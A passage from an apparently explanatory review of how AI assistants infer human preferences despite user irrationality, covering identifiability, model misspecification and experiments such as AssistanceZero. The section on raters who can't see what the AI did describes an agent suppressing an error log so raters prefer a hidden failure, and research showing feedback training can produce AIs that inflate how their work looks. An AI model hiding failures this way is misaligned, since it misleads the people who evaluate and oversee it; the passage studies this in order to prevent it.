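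*Zero-Shot Assistance* presents advice as fairly safe because people can ignore bad suggestions. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that good suggestions can also do harm if people follow only some of them. In their example, a user can turn left for a safe reward of 0.5, or turn right and face a second choice between +1 and −1. Left alone, this user always takes the safe option, and at the second choice they would pick at random. The best plan is to go right twice, so an assistant that knows the task suggests that. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability p, their average reward is

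(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0) = 0.5 − 0.5p + p²

At p = 0.25 this is 0.44, which is worse than no advice. The advice helps only if the user accepts more than half the suggestions. Below that, the assistant should recommend the safe option.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant therefore estimates how often the user accepts suggestions and what they do when they reject one. Like Laidlaw and Dragan's model, it doesn't need to explain the behaviour. In a small grid world where some landmarks attracted or repelled the user, it did significantly better than an assistant that always suggested the best move, at least for users who accepted 30% of suggestions or fewer. The worst errors came from greatly overestimating how often the user would accept a suggestion. When acceptance fell over time, the assistant learned to save its suggestions for the moments that mattered. Dieckow and Murena tested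 it only on simulated users, and they say it needs to be tested on realistic tasks and with people.

### Raters who can't see what the AI did

False beliefs also matter when the person's job is to judge the assistant. Suppose an AI agent has to install a program, and a rater compares two attempts by reading the logs. Both attempts failed. The first log shows an error message, but the agent suppressed the error message in the second attempt. The rater sees no error in the second log, thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked, and prefers that attempt.

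A reward model that treats raters' preference for a clean log as accurate learns to score a hidden failure above a visible one, and training on it rewards the agent for hiding errors. Adding raters would not correct this as it would correct label noise, because they would all see the same clean log and the reward model would only become more confident in the wrong ranking.

Now suppose the reward model includes the rater's belief. If a working installation is worth r and a failed one is worth 0, whether or not the failure is hidden, the rater compares 0.9r with 0. Preferring the clean log then implies only that r is positive. From this choice, the reward model learns that the rater wants the program to work, and it gives the agent no reward for hiding the error.

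In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation in general. Their evaluator forms a belief about what the AI did from partial observations, and is Boltzmann-rational with respect to that belief. They prove that, under certain conditions, ordinary training on such feedback produces an AI that makes its performance look better than it is or goes to unnecessary lengths to make a good impression. If the learning algorithm has an accurate model of how the evaluator forms beliefs, the feedback is sometimes enough to recover what the evaluator wants, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however much feedback there is.

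In the installation example, the ambiguity would disappear only if we assumed that a failure is equally bad whether or not anyone sees it. Without that assumption, feedback on the clean log reveals only the average value of hidden success and hidden failure, weighted 90% and 10%. A rater who values hidden success at 1 and hidden failure at 0 gives the same feedback as one who values both at 0.9, but only the first minds being deceived.

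Someone also has to supply the 90% figure. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) relax the need for an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs and propose building a rougher one from large pretrained AI models. This would be useful if it works, because evaluators are least likely to know what an AI did when the task is too hard for them to check.

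## Can behaviour alone tell a mistake from a preference?

The methods in the last section all needed someone to supply information in advance, such as a list of possible biases, a known goal or a figure for what a rater believes. Without such information, an assistant generally can't work out which actions were mistakes, however much behaviour it observes. The problem is one of identifiability, which means whether data can single out one value of a hidden quantity. Behaviour generally doesn't single out one set of preferences, even for people who never make mistakes.

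### Ambiguity without any mistakes

Suppose a perfectly rational driver reaches a junction where the left road leads to her office and the right road leads to the airport, and she turns left. Being at the office may be worth 10 to her, or turning left may be worth 10 and she doesn't care where she ends up. Both explanations fit every trip she makes on this map.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this kind of ambiguity in 2000, in the paper that introduced IRL. Some of it is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change what the person prefers. A more troublesome kind comes from what researchers call reward shaping. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

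r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the next step counts compared with this one, and E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states the action might lead to. Under this change, the person gains a state's h when they set off for it and loses it when they leave, so their best choices stay the same. In the driver's case, setting h to 10 at the office and 0 elsewhere (with γ = 1) moves the whole reward from being at the office to turning left.

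If roadworks swap the two roads, the two explanations predict different behaviour: a driver who values the office turns right, while one who values turning left goes to the airport. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) warns more generally that rewards which explain the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Watching the driver after the swap could therefore help show which explanation is right. If a person always acts optimally, observing her in a wide enough range of environments identifies her rewards, except for the harmless rescaling.

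### Four explanations for one commute

If the person may be irrational, observing them in a range of environments may no longer reveal their preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits every explanation of behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases, false beliefs and limits. A pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the assistant already knows π exactly, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to a shortage of data.

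Take the woman who drives the long road to work every day. All four of these pairs predict her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for the long road | Reward for the short road | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the road with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Booking the long road |
| Takes the road with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Booking the short road |
| Takes the long road whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes a difference |
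| Takes the best road she thinks is open, and thinks the short one is closed | 0 | 1 | Telling her that it is open |

The bottom row is the false belief from the earlier sections. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the other three rows for any policy π. Let R_π be a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces π. So does a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, if the rewards' signs are reversed. A planner that always outputs π reproduces it with a reward of zero everywhere.

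Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that outputs the given policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. They also cite earlier work by others showing that, whatever the assistant then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

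Opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour without assuming anyone as implausible as a woman who always takes the road she likes least. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his confidence that he holds the two cards. These rewards are exact opposites, but Alice pursues her goal reasonably in both cases.

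### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Ideally, this would rule out the planner that picks the worst road. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Suppose we have the shortest program for the intended explanation, which includes the woman's real preferences and biases. Running its planner on its reward function gives her policy. A few more lines turn this into an explanation whose planner ignores rewards. They run the original program, do whatever it outputs, and set the reward to zero, so the result is only slightly longer than the intended explanation. A few lines also produce R_π and the planner that maximises it. However neatly the intended explanation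 compresses her behaviour, the degenerate explanations can reuse the same compression.

Two minus signs turn any pair of reward and planner into an equally simple pair that produces the same behaviour. The new pair has the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

These arguments show only that the degenerate explanations are about as simple as the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the degenerate explanations are simpler still, because the intended one has to include facts that behaviour doesn't determine. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended explanation has to specify how much of each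 price was bias, while a program that merely reproduces the prices can leave that out.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is a single character, but they would already need to know the explanation. Requiring only the reward function or only the planner to be simple also fails. The simplest reward function is zero everywhere, and choosing the action with the highest reward is about as simple as a planner can be.

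Armstrong and Mindermann call the theorem's proof nearly trivial, and it's easy to read too much into the result. It applies to an assistant that considers every conceivable planner, and nobody builds one. The systems in earlier sections start with a short list of planners, often just the Boltzmann-rational one. Data can show that nothing on such a list fits, as with the robot that couldn't represent why people kept the cup away from their bodies, but it can't show that an explanation that fits is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann call the choice of list a normative assumption, because it includes a view of what counts as roughly rational.

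### Better prediction doesn't find the errors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined giving an AI unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking it to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

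The table already predicts perfectly, so engineers can't improve it in the usual way, by making it predict better. For the commuter it contains "long road" every morning, and an assistant that copies it will book the long road. To do better than she does, the assistant has to know which entries are errors, and the table doesn't include that information. The assistant therefore also needs an error model, which in Christiano's words "isn't an afterthought".

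He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. He doubts that this will extend to designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that a full account of how people depart from rationality would be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour, and that cognitive science may eventually conclude that the question wasn't well defined. The first suspicion is plausible, but many assistants don't need a full account. An assistant that suggests routes only has to model the few mistakes that drivers commonly make about roads.

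### The same problem in economics

Economists have run into this problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of choices people make over time, such as when to replace a car. Prediction often isn't enough for them either. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers wanted to know what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so they had little history to extrapolate from and had to estimate what car owners wanted.

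Behaviour in these models depends on rewards, on beliefs about where each action leads, and on the discount factor. Suppose there are ten situations with two options each. The person's choice probabilities then provide ten independent numbers, one for each situation. Those ten numbers can't determine all the unknowns, which include 20 rewards, one discount factor and 180 numbers for the beliefs (nine for each of the 20 actions, since the chances of landing in each of the ten situations must add up to 1).

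A trivial solution always fits. If someone takes the long road 80% of the time, let the reward be ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for the long road and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the short one. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula then returns

e^(−0.22) / (e^(−0.22) + e^(−1.61)) = 0.8

The same recipe works in every situation. In the economists' version of the model, it also makes the total value of every situation zero, so the person has no reason to think ahead. The data therefore fit a person who plans years in advance and a person who enjoys each action for its own sake equally well. The recipe resembles R_π, which also rewards people for doing whatever they do.

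Economists get round this by adding assumptions or finding special data. The review covers several options:

| Assumption or extra data | What it helps to recover | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The person's beliefs match reality | Rewards, though other restrictions are needed too | The person is misinformed |
| The reward of one action is known in every situation | All the other rewards, if beliefs and the discount factor are also known | The assumed reward is wrong |
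| All the rewards are known | Beliefs, if they have a simple enough form | The person wants something else |
| The same person acts in two sufficiently different environments | Rewards, up to a constant | The person misunderstands one of the environments |
| Experts plan over different horizons | Rewards and discount factors | The experts want different things |

The top row is the standard assumption in economics, where it is called rational expectations. It leads to the opposite of the right conclusion about the commuter. If her beliefs match reality, she knows the short road is open, so she must prefer the long one.

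Fixing the reward of one action is more reasonable when that action's reward is naturally zero. A study of people reading serialised fiction set the reward for giving up on the story to zero and measured the other rewards against it. But Rawat and Rust warn that fixing the reward at the wrong value produces incorrect rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly.

Professional tennis is probably the best example of a setting where the rewards are known. Rust and colleagues assumed that a server wants to win the game, which hardly anyone would dispute, and used the direction of serves to estimate what players believed about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why players serve suboptimally. An assistant usually has the opposite problem, because it has a fair idea of the facts but doesn't know much about the person's goal.

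Sometimes the assistant doesn't need the full answer. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward that fits the person's behaviour. Likewise, the commuter's assistant could send its message without first deciding whether she knew the short road was open. Rawat and Rust also report that economists and machine learning researchers have done relatively little work on people with limited reasoning ability, including how to tell a failure to optimise from a false belief.

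### Assuming only part of the answer

A designer can assume something about how people make decisions without assuming that they are perfectly rational. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides the planner's parameters into those the designer fixes by assumption and those the system infers. Someone studying a doctor might fix how the doctor weighs the cost of tests against the harm of a missed diagnosis, then use the doctor's decisions to estimate how optimistic their beliefs are.

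This avoids the impossibility result. The belief parameter worked this way in the commuting example, where the designer fixed everything except the woman's preference and whether she thought the short road was closed.

However, any mistake in the fixed part causes a mistake in the inferred part. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that models only one bias, a preference for immediate rewards, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

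### Learning the biases from known goals

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid specifying the bias. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, prone to temptation, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type came with and without random noise, making twelve kinds in all.

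In one version, the system learned how the demonstrator planned from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 new grids. Another version, which had no known rewards, began with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each version by how much reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

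| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward, average of 12 kinds |
|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner starts out optimal, then adapts | 86.4% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

The version that learned from scratch is the most instructive. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, more than any other version, and the rewards it had inferred were almost worthless. That is about as direct a demonstration of Christiano's argument as one could ask for. (The reported score is exactly 2.6% for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, which is odd, but a variant that trained the planner and the rewards in alternation also failed, with −3.9%.)

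Learning the planner made the recovered rewards less accurate, because a neural network plans only approximately. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact calculation recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases.

Their figures only partly support this. The exact calculation beat the learned planner for every demonstrator without random noise, including the biased ones. They suggest that assuming optimality works in such cases because a biased demonstrator still tends to end up at the best square, which reveals where it is. But when an otherwise optimal demonstrator made random errors, the exact calculation fell to 8.7%. Its average over all twelve kinds of demonstrator was 71.9%. A fairer comparison would use an exact calculation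 that allowed for noise, but they don't report one.

The experiments had no human participants, and no person would do 7,000 tasks with known goals just to calibrate the method. The method also assumes that someone plans in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it failed for the optimistic people in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. The method also requires someone to know the rewards in the training tasks. But it is much easier to defend the assumption that a person who agreed to fetch the red block is trying to do so than the assumption that they have a particular bias.

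### Changing the situation, or asking

New environments settle the rational driver's preferences, but no number of them would settle everyone's. A person who maximises R and a person who minimises −R do the same thing in every environment, so no experiment on behaviour can separate them.

Observing people in new situations is still a very good way to separate plausible explanations of their behaviour. If the commuter learns that the short road is open, her next few trips will reveal a lot about her preference. If Alice can see Bob's cards, her next call or fold will show whether she wants his money. Both inferences assume that the person is trying to get what she wants, and this assumption rules out the reversed rewards.

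The planner also affects which situations are informative. Chan and colleagues give an example with two rewards close to a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so watching them doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimistic person risks heading for the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism learns the person's preference, but one who assumes rationality might conclude that the person doesn't mind falling in.

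The assistant could also ask the person. In theory, this adds nothing new, because Christiano's table of everything the person would do already includes what they would say, and the impossibility result applies to speech as much as to driving. To learn from the answers, the assistant needs to assume that people mostly mean what they say. With that modest assumption, it can in practice learn more from one remark, such as "I thought it was closed", than from watching a hundred commutes.

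Answers are less reliable when the question is about values or about rationality itself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values shift with the order of the questions. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. An assistant that asked these people which of their choices were mistakes would have got different replies before and after. (Whether disagreement between people is noise or a lasting difference is a separate problem, which arises with preference data.)

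### What people take for granted about each other

An obvious objection is that people work out each other's goals every day. Someone who sees a neighbour pulling at a locked door assumes that the neighbour wants to open it, not that he enjoys pulling at doors. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements and often agree on them. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

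This is the most useful of the replies, because it suggests where a designer might get the missing assumptions. An assistant could learn what people usually count as a mistake from the comments they make about each other. The theorem allows this, but trusting those comments is still an assumption, though it seems a safe one for locked doors and closed roads.

Relying on people's judgements to tell mistakes from preferences is less safe where those judgements diverge. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people split almost evenly even over how to explain a walker's choice of lunch. An assistant trained on such judgements would learn the majority's view of what counts as a mistake and apply it to people who meant what they did.

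## What does a wrong model of the person cost?

Every assistant so far relies on a user model that someone chose in advance, and behaviour alone can't confirm the choice. People are more complicated than any model a designer will write down, so it will be wrong somewhere. If small errors in the model always led to small errors about what the person wants, designers could improve their models bit by bit and expect the assistant to improve too.

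### A small error in the worst place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine whether this is true. Their assistant watches a person and picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most probable under its user model. They compare the model with the person's real behaviour using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

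The first result is discouraging, and applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a slider. For any user model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model as little as you like in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the observed ones. Yet the assistant's estimate of that person's rewards has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

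Suppose someone who likes quiet music sets a volume slider, and the assistant's model correctly predicts mostly low settings. However, the person picks a tiny stretch at the very top of the slider, a trillionth of its length, a billion times more often than the model predicts. They still land there less than once in a thousand tries, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But if the assistant observes only one try and it is one of these, it concludes that they like loud music.

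Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data fall. That seems right. The top setting is this person's "most likely" action only in that the probability density peaks there, and they hardly ever choose it.

### When the error stays in proportion

The second result is more hopeful. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the inferred reward satisfies

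E[(θ̃ − θ*)²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̃ is the inferred value, θ* is the true one, and D is the KL divergence averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c is a lower bound on how sharply each action's log probability curves downwards as θ changes. The condition is that c is above zero for both the model and the person.

Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become attractive again at higher values of θ. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But the condition can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees someone go up in that grid can't tell from that move which of the two ranges θ is in.

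A simple example shows how tight the bound is. A commuter prefers the long road by one unit and knows that both roads are open. Her β is 0.8, but the assistant assumes 1. She takes the long road 69% of the time, so with plenty of data the assistant infers a preference of 0.8 units, and the squared error is 0.04. D is about 0.0042. If the assistant considers only preferences of up to one unit either way, the bound is 0.061, which is fairly close to the actual squared error. If it allows preferences of up to five units, the bound rises to 1.25, which would permit an error larger than the preference itself. The bound loosens because people with strong preferences choose so consistently that their behaviour barely changes with θ, which makes c very small.

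Hong and colleagues also prove that D grows at most in proportion to two kinds of mistake about the person. One is a mistake about what the person believes their actions will do, and the other is a mistake about how short-sighted they are. For short-sightedness, the bound is

D ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the right-hand side is 500. A divergence that large would mean the model considered the person's behaviour practically impossible, so here the bound says nothing useful about the size of the error. It does guarantee that the error disappears as the two discount factors come together.

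In simulations, however, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. This was true in all three of the small grids that simulated people crossed towards a goal worth 3, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Their moves went astray 30% of the time; some of them underestimated that risk and others were short-sighted. The pattern also held in Lunar Lander, where θ was the position of the landing pad, for simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

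The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and used it as the true human. They varied the assistant's user model from a near-optimal pilot to an exact copy of that network. As the model became more like the network, the assistant got better at locating the landing pad and never failed suddenly.

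This is encouraging, but in the experiment the user model moved in a straight line towards the right answer. Real designers correct one bias at a time without knowing what the others are. Two errors may have been cancelling each other out, so correcting only one could make the model worse. The reward parameter was also a single number, which limited how strange the conclusions could be.

### Which mistakes are harmless

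*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) removes the problem of limited data by assuming the assistant knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. The assistant then finds a reward function that reproduces this behaviour under its assumed model of the person. Skalse and Abate use two standards to judge whether that reward function is usable. The first is that it has the same best policies as the true reward function, and the second, stricter one is that it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one does.

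For an assistant that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, the answers are as follows:

| What the assistant gets wrong | Best policies guaranteed correct? | Full ranking guaranteed correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of errors, if the person still takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | Yes | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| What the person's actions lead to | No | No |

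The second row covers the flat slip rate from the cursor example. Suppose someone takes the best of three roads 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, although one is slightly worse and the other is dreadful. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, options chosen equally often have equal value, so the assistant infers that both roads are worse than the best one by the same amount. This error does no harm while the best road is open, but if that road closes, the assistant has no reason to choose the slightly worse road over the dreadful one.

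An assistant that assumes perfect rationality has no such margin. Skalse and Abate prove that it loses its guarantee if it is wrong in any way about how the person behaves. A maximum-entropy model falls in between, since it still gets the full ranking right if its only mistake is how random it assumes the person's choices are.

The first row assumes unlimited data, in which case a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards and leaves their order the same. Ghosal and colleagues found that an overestimated β can do real damage, but their assistants had only a few pieces of feedback.

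### A job that pays a year late

The discount factor is a more awkward case, because designers often pick it somewhat arbitrarily and researchers' estimates for people vary widely.

Suppose a job pays 100 and costs someone 97 in trouble. The money arrives a year after the work, and she values money a year away at 90% of money now, so the job is worth 90 − 97 = −7 to her. With β = 0.1, she accepts such jobs 33% of the time. An assistant knows the pay and her β but assumes a discount factor of 0.95. To explain the same behaviour, it needs a level of trouble x that satisfies

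95 − x = −7

so it concludes that the job costs her 102 in trouble. Then the same job comes up with payment on the day. The assistant turns it down on her behalf, because 100 − 102 = −2, although she would have gained 3.

The mistake about the discount factor matters here because the job's benefits and the trouble it causes her are nearly equal. If the trouble had been only 50, the assistant would have estimated the job's net value at 45 instead of 50 and accepted it.

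Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes the assistant's inferred reward function badly wrong for some people. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. For those people, the inferred reward function is about 0.5 from the true one, which is roughly the distance between almost any two reward functions picked at random.

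The reason is the reward shaping described in the previous section, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward without changing anyone's best choices. The two terms cancel out over time only for someone who discounts by exactly that γ. For anyone else, shaping leaves behind

(γ̃ − γ*) × h(s′)

and h can be as large as we like. With discount factors only 0.001 apart, an h of 10,000 leaves 10 units of reward that the person never felt.

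They prove the same for the transition model, which describes what the person expects each action to lead to. Behaviour reveals only how much people value the average of the outcomes they expect. If the assistant is wrong about how likely the person thinks each outcome is, it can assign the wrong values to those outcomes. The commuter who thinks the short road is closed is an extreme case, but the theorem also applies when the assistant's error is arbitrarily small.

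The example of the job is consistent with both these results and those of Hong and colleagues, although the two seem to contradict each other. The error in the inferred trouble is 100 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 5. This is proportional to the gap between the discount factors, as Hong and colleagues would expect, and large enough to reverse a decision, as Skalse and Abate warn.

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' earlier analysis because it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition". They reject the way Hong and colleagues measure distance because opposite preferences can be numerically close, such as preferring road A by 0.01 units and preferring road B by 0.01 units.

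On Skalse and Abate's scale, confusing a slight preference for road A with an equally slight preference for the other road is the worst possible error, although the person would barely notice which road the assistant picked. With β = 1, they would choose road A 50.25% of the time in one case and 49.75% in the other. In near-ties like this, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. There is still a reason to ignore the strength of a preference, because choices alone don't separate it from β.

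The worst cases may also disappear if the assistant considers fewer reward functions. For example, if it knows that only one step in the task carries reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policy is best. Assistants that look for one folder or one cup are close to this situation, which may partly explain why they work better than one would expect from the general theorems.

### Treating ordinary behaviour as teaching

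A user model can also be wrong about the purpose of a person's actions. Someone who wants to show an assistant what they like may act differently from someone who is just doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan call the first person pedagogic and the second literal, and ask which is safer for the assistant to assume.

Suppose a user wants the email assistant to flag either all work messages or only the boss's, and the two goals are equally likely. The user flags one message and the assistant takes over. As in the newsletter example, the right policy scores 10, the wrong one scores −10, and asking a question, which gets a reliable answer, subtracts 1. A literal user who wants all work messages flagged is equally likely to flag a message from the boss or from a colleague. A pedagogic user with the same goal always flags the colleague's, because that rules out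 the other goal.

Now the user flags the boss's message. An assistant that assumes a literal user puts the probability of "boss only" at two thirds, so it asks. An assistant that assumes a pedagogic user reasons that a good teacher who wanted all work messages would have flagged the colleague's. It is certain of "boss only" and doesn't ask. The average results over both goals are:

| | Assistant assumes a literal user | Assistant assumes a pedagogic user |
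|---|---|---|
| User is literal | 9.25 | 5 |
| User is pedagogic | 9.5 | 10 |

Failing to recognise a teacher reduces the result by 0.5, from 10 to 9.5, while assuming there is a teacher when there isn't reduces it by 4.25, from 9.25 to 5.

Milli and Dragan prove from the definitions that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the assistant want the same outcome. The pedagogic person adapts to the literal assistant, so that pair does at least as well as two literal partners. The literal assistant is already the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with one that expects teaching can't improve the result.

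The pedagogic model includes the plain one as a step, but it leads to stronger conclusions from the same action, so it is more dangerous when it is wrong. A designer can reduce the danger by treating whether the person is teaching as another hidden parameter. In the email example, the assistant should then keep asking after the boss's message unless it is at least 89% sure that the user is teaching. This keeps most of the benefit of the literal assumption with almost no downside.

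### Building a house from a hidden plan

Those results concern what an assistant infers, in settings small enough to analyse by hand. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests how the choice of user model affects what an assistant does on a much larger task. The person has to build a house in Minecraft, a video game where players build things from blocks. Only the person can see the plan for the house.

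The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each holds one of ten block types, including air, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Either player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A correct placement or removal scores +1 and an incorrect one −1, so placing a block that is correct with probability p is worth

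p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. Ignoring later effects, the assistant should place a block only if it is more than 50% sure of it. Digging out foundations requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding the decorations requires a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the task as an assistance game, but they choose a model of the person first and keep it fixed while they train the assistant, which turns the game into an assistant POMDP. They first tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, but even the best of many variants built only 7.2% of the house. An assistant that knows nothing about the plan usually gets blocks wrong, so it quickly learns not to build, before it has learned to infer what the person wants.

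AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A chess program is given the rules and the score, but here the next state depends on what the person does and the score depends on the hidden plan. The network therefore also predicts the person's next action and the probability of each block type at each position. The search uses these predictions to simulate continuations, tries the promising ones more often, and estimates which action is best. Training then makes the network more likely to choose the actions the search rated best, and corrects its predictions using what happened.

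With a simulated builder that imitated human play, this assistant built 27% of each house and reduced the builder's work from 200 block actions to 158, and more of the house got built. It did equally well with search switched off after training, so the trained network didn't need it. Without a memory of earlier actions, the assistant added slightly more wrong blocks than right ones. It can do little to help unless it infers the plan from what the person has already built, whereas in Lunar Lander a copilot could often help by steadying the craft.

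### Eight simulated builders

The researchers still had to decide which simulated person to train with, so they compared eight. Two learned to build by maximising reward. One of these used AlphaZero, and the other used PPO with added randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three more imitated recordings of five real people, who built alone in nine sessions and with an expert human helper in another nine. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the sessions with a helper, and one from all 18. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model and adds a search for actions that earn more reward.

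The table lists the two reward-based models and, for each of the other models, the version that used all the recordings. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real people's actions when they build alone, so lower is better.

| Simulated builder | Cross-entropy | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
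| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the imitation model typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about one in seven, while PPO gave it about one in 200,000. The reward-based builders were also far too fast. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier studies, including a 2019 paper by Micah Carroll and others, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had also found that reward-based models predict people poorly.

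Pure imitation, by contrast, predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated and led it into situations the recordings didn't cover. Adding a search made its predictions slightly worse but its pace much closer to that of real people. With a stronger search setting, it built 39% of the house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. With a weaker one, it predicted single actions better but built more slowly than people did.

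Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight builders and tested each assistant with all eight, for 100 episodes per pair. Assistants trained with the two reward-based builders did worst. Those trained with the piKL builders did best, both in how much of the house got finished and how much work they saved the builder.

A plausible explanation is that a near-rational builder makes every block look deliberate. An assistant trained with one has little practice with hesitation, detours and wrong blocks, so it may treat them as deliberate too. The imitation models contain people's habits, and the search keeps the simulated builder reasonably competent. None of the eight models has a parameter for a particular bias. On this task, simulating behaviour realistically seems to have mattered more than explaining it.

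Six of the eight test partners came from the same recordings, though, so the comparison favours assistants trained with one of those six. These assistants were tested mostly with partners similar to the one they trained with. This selection of test partners is reasonable if real people resemble the recordings, and the table suggests that they do, but it makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret.

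### From simulated users to real ones

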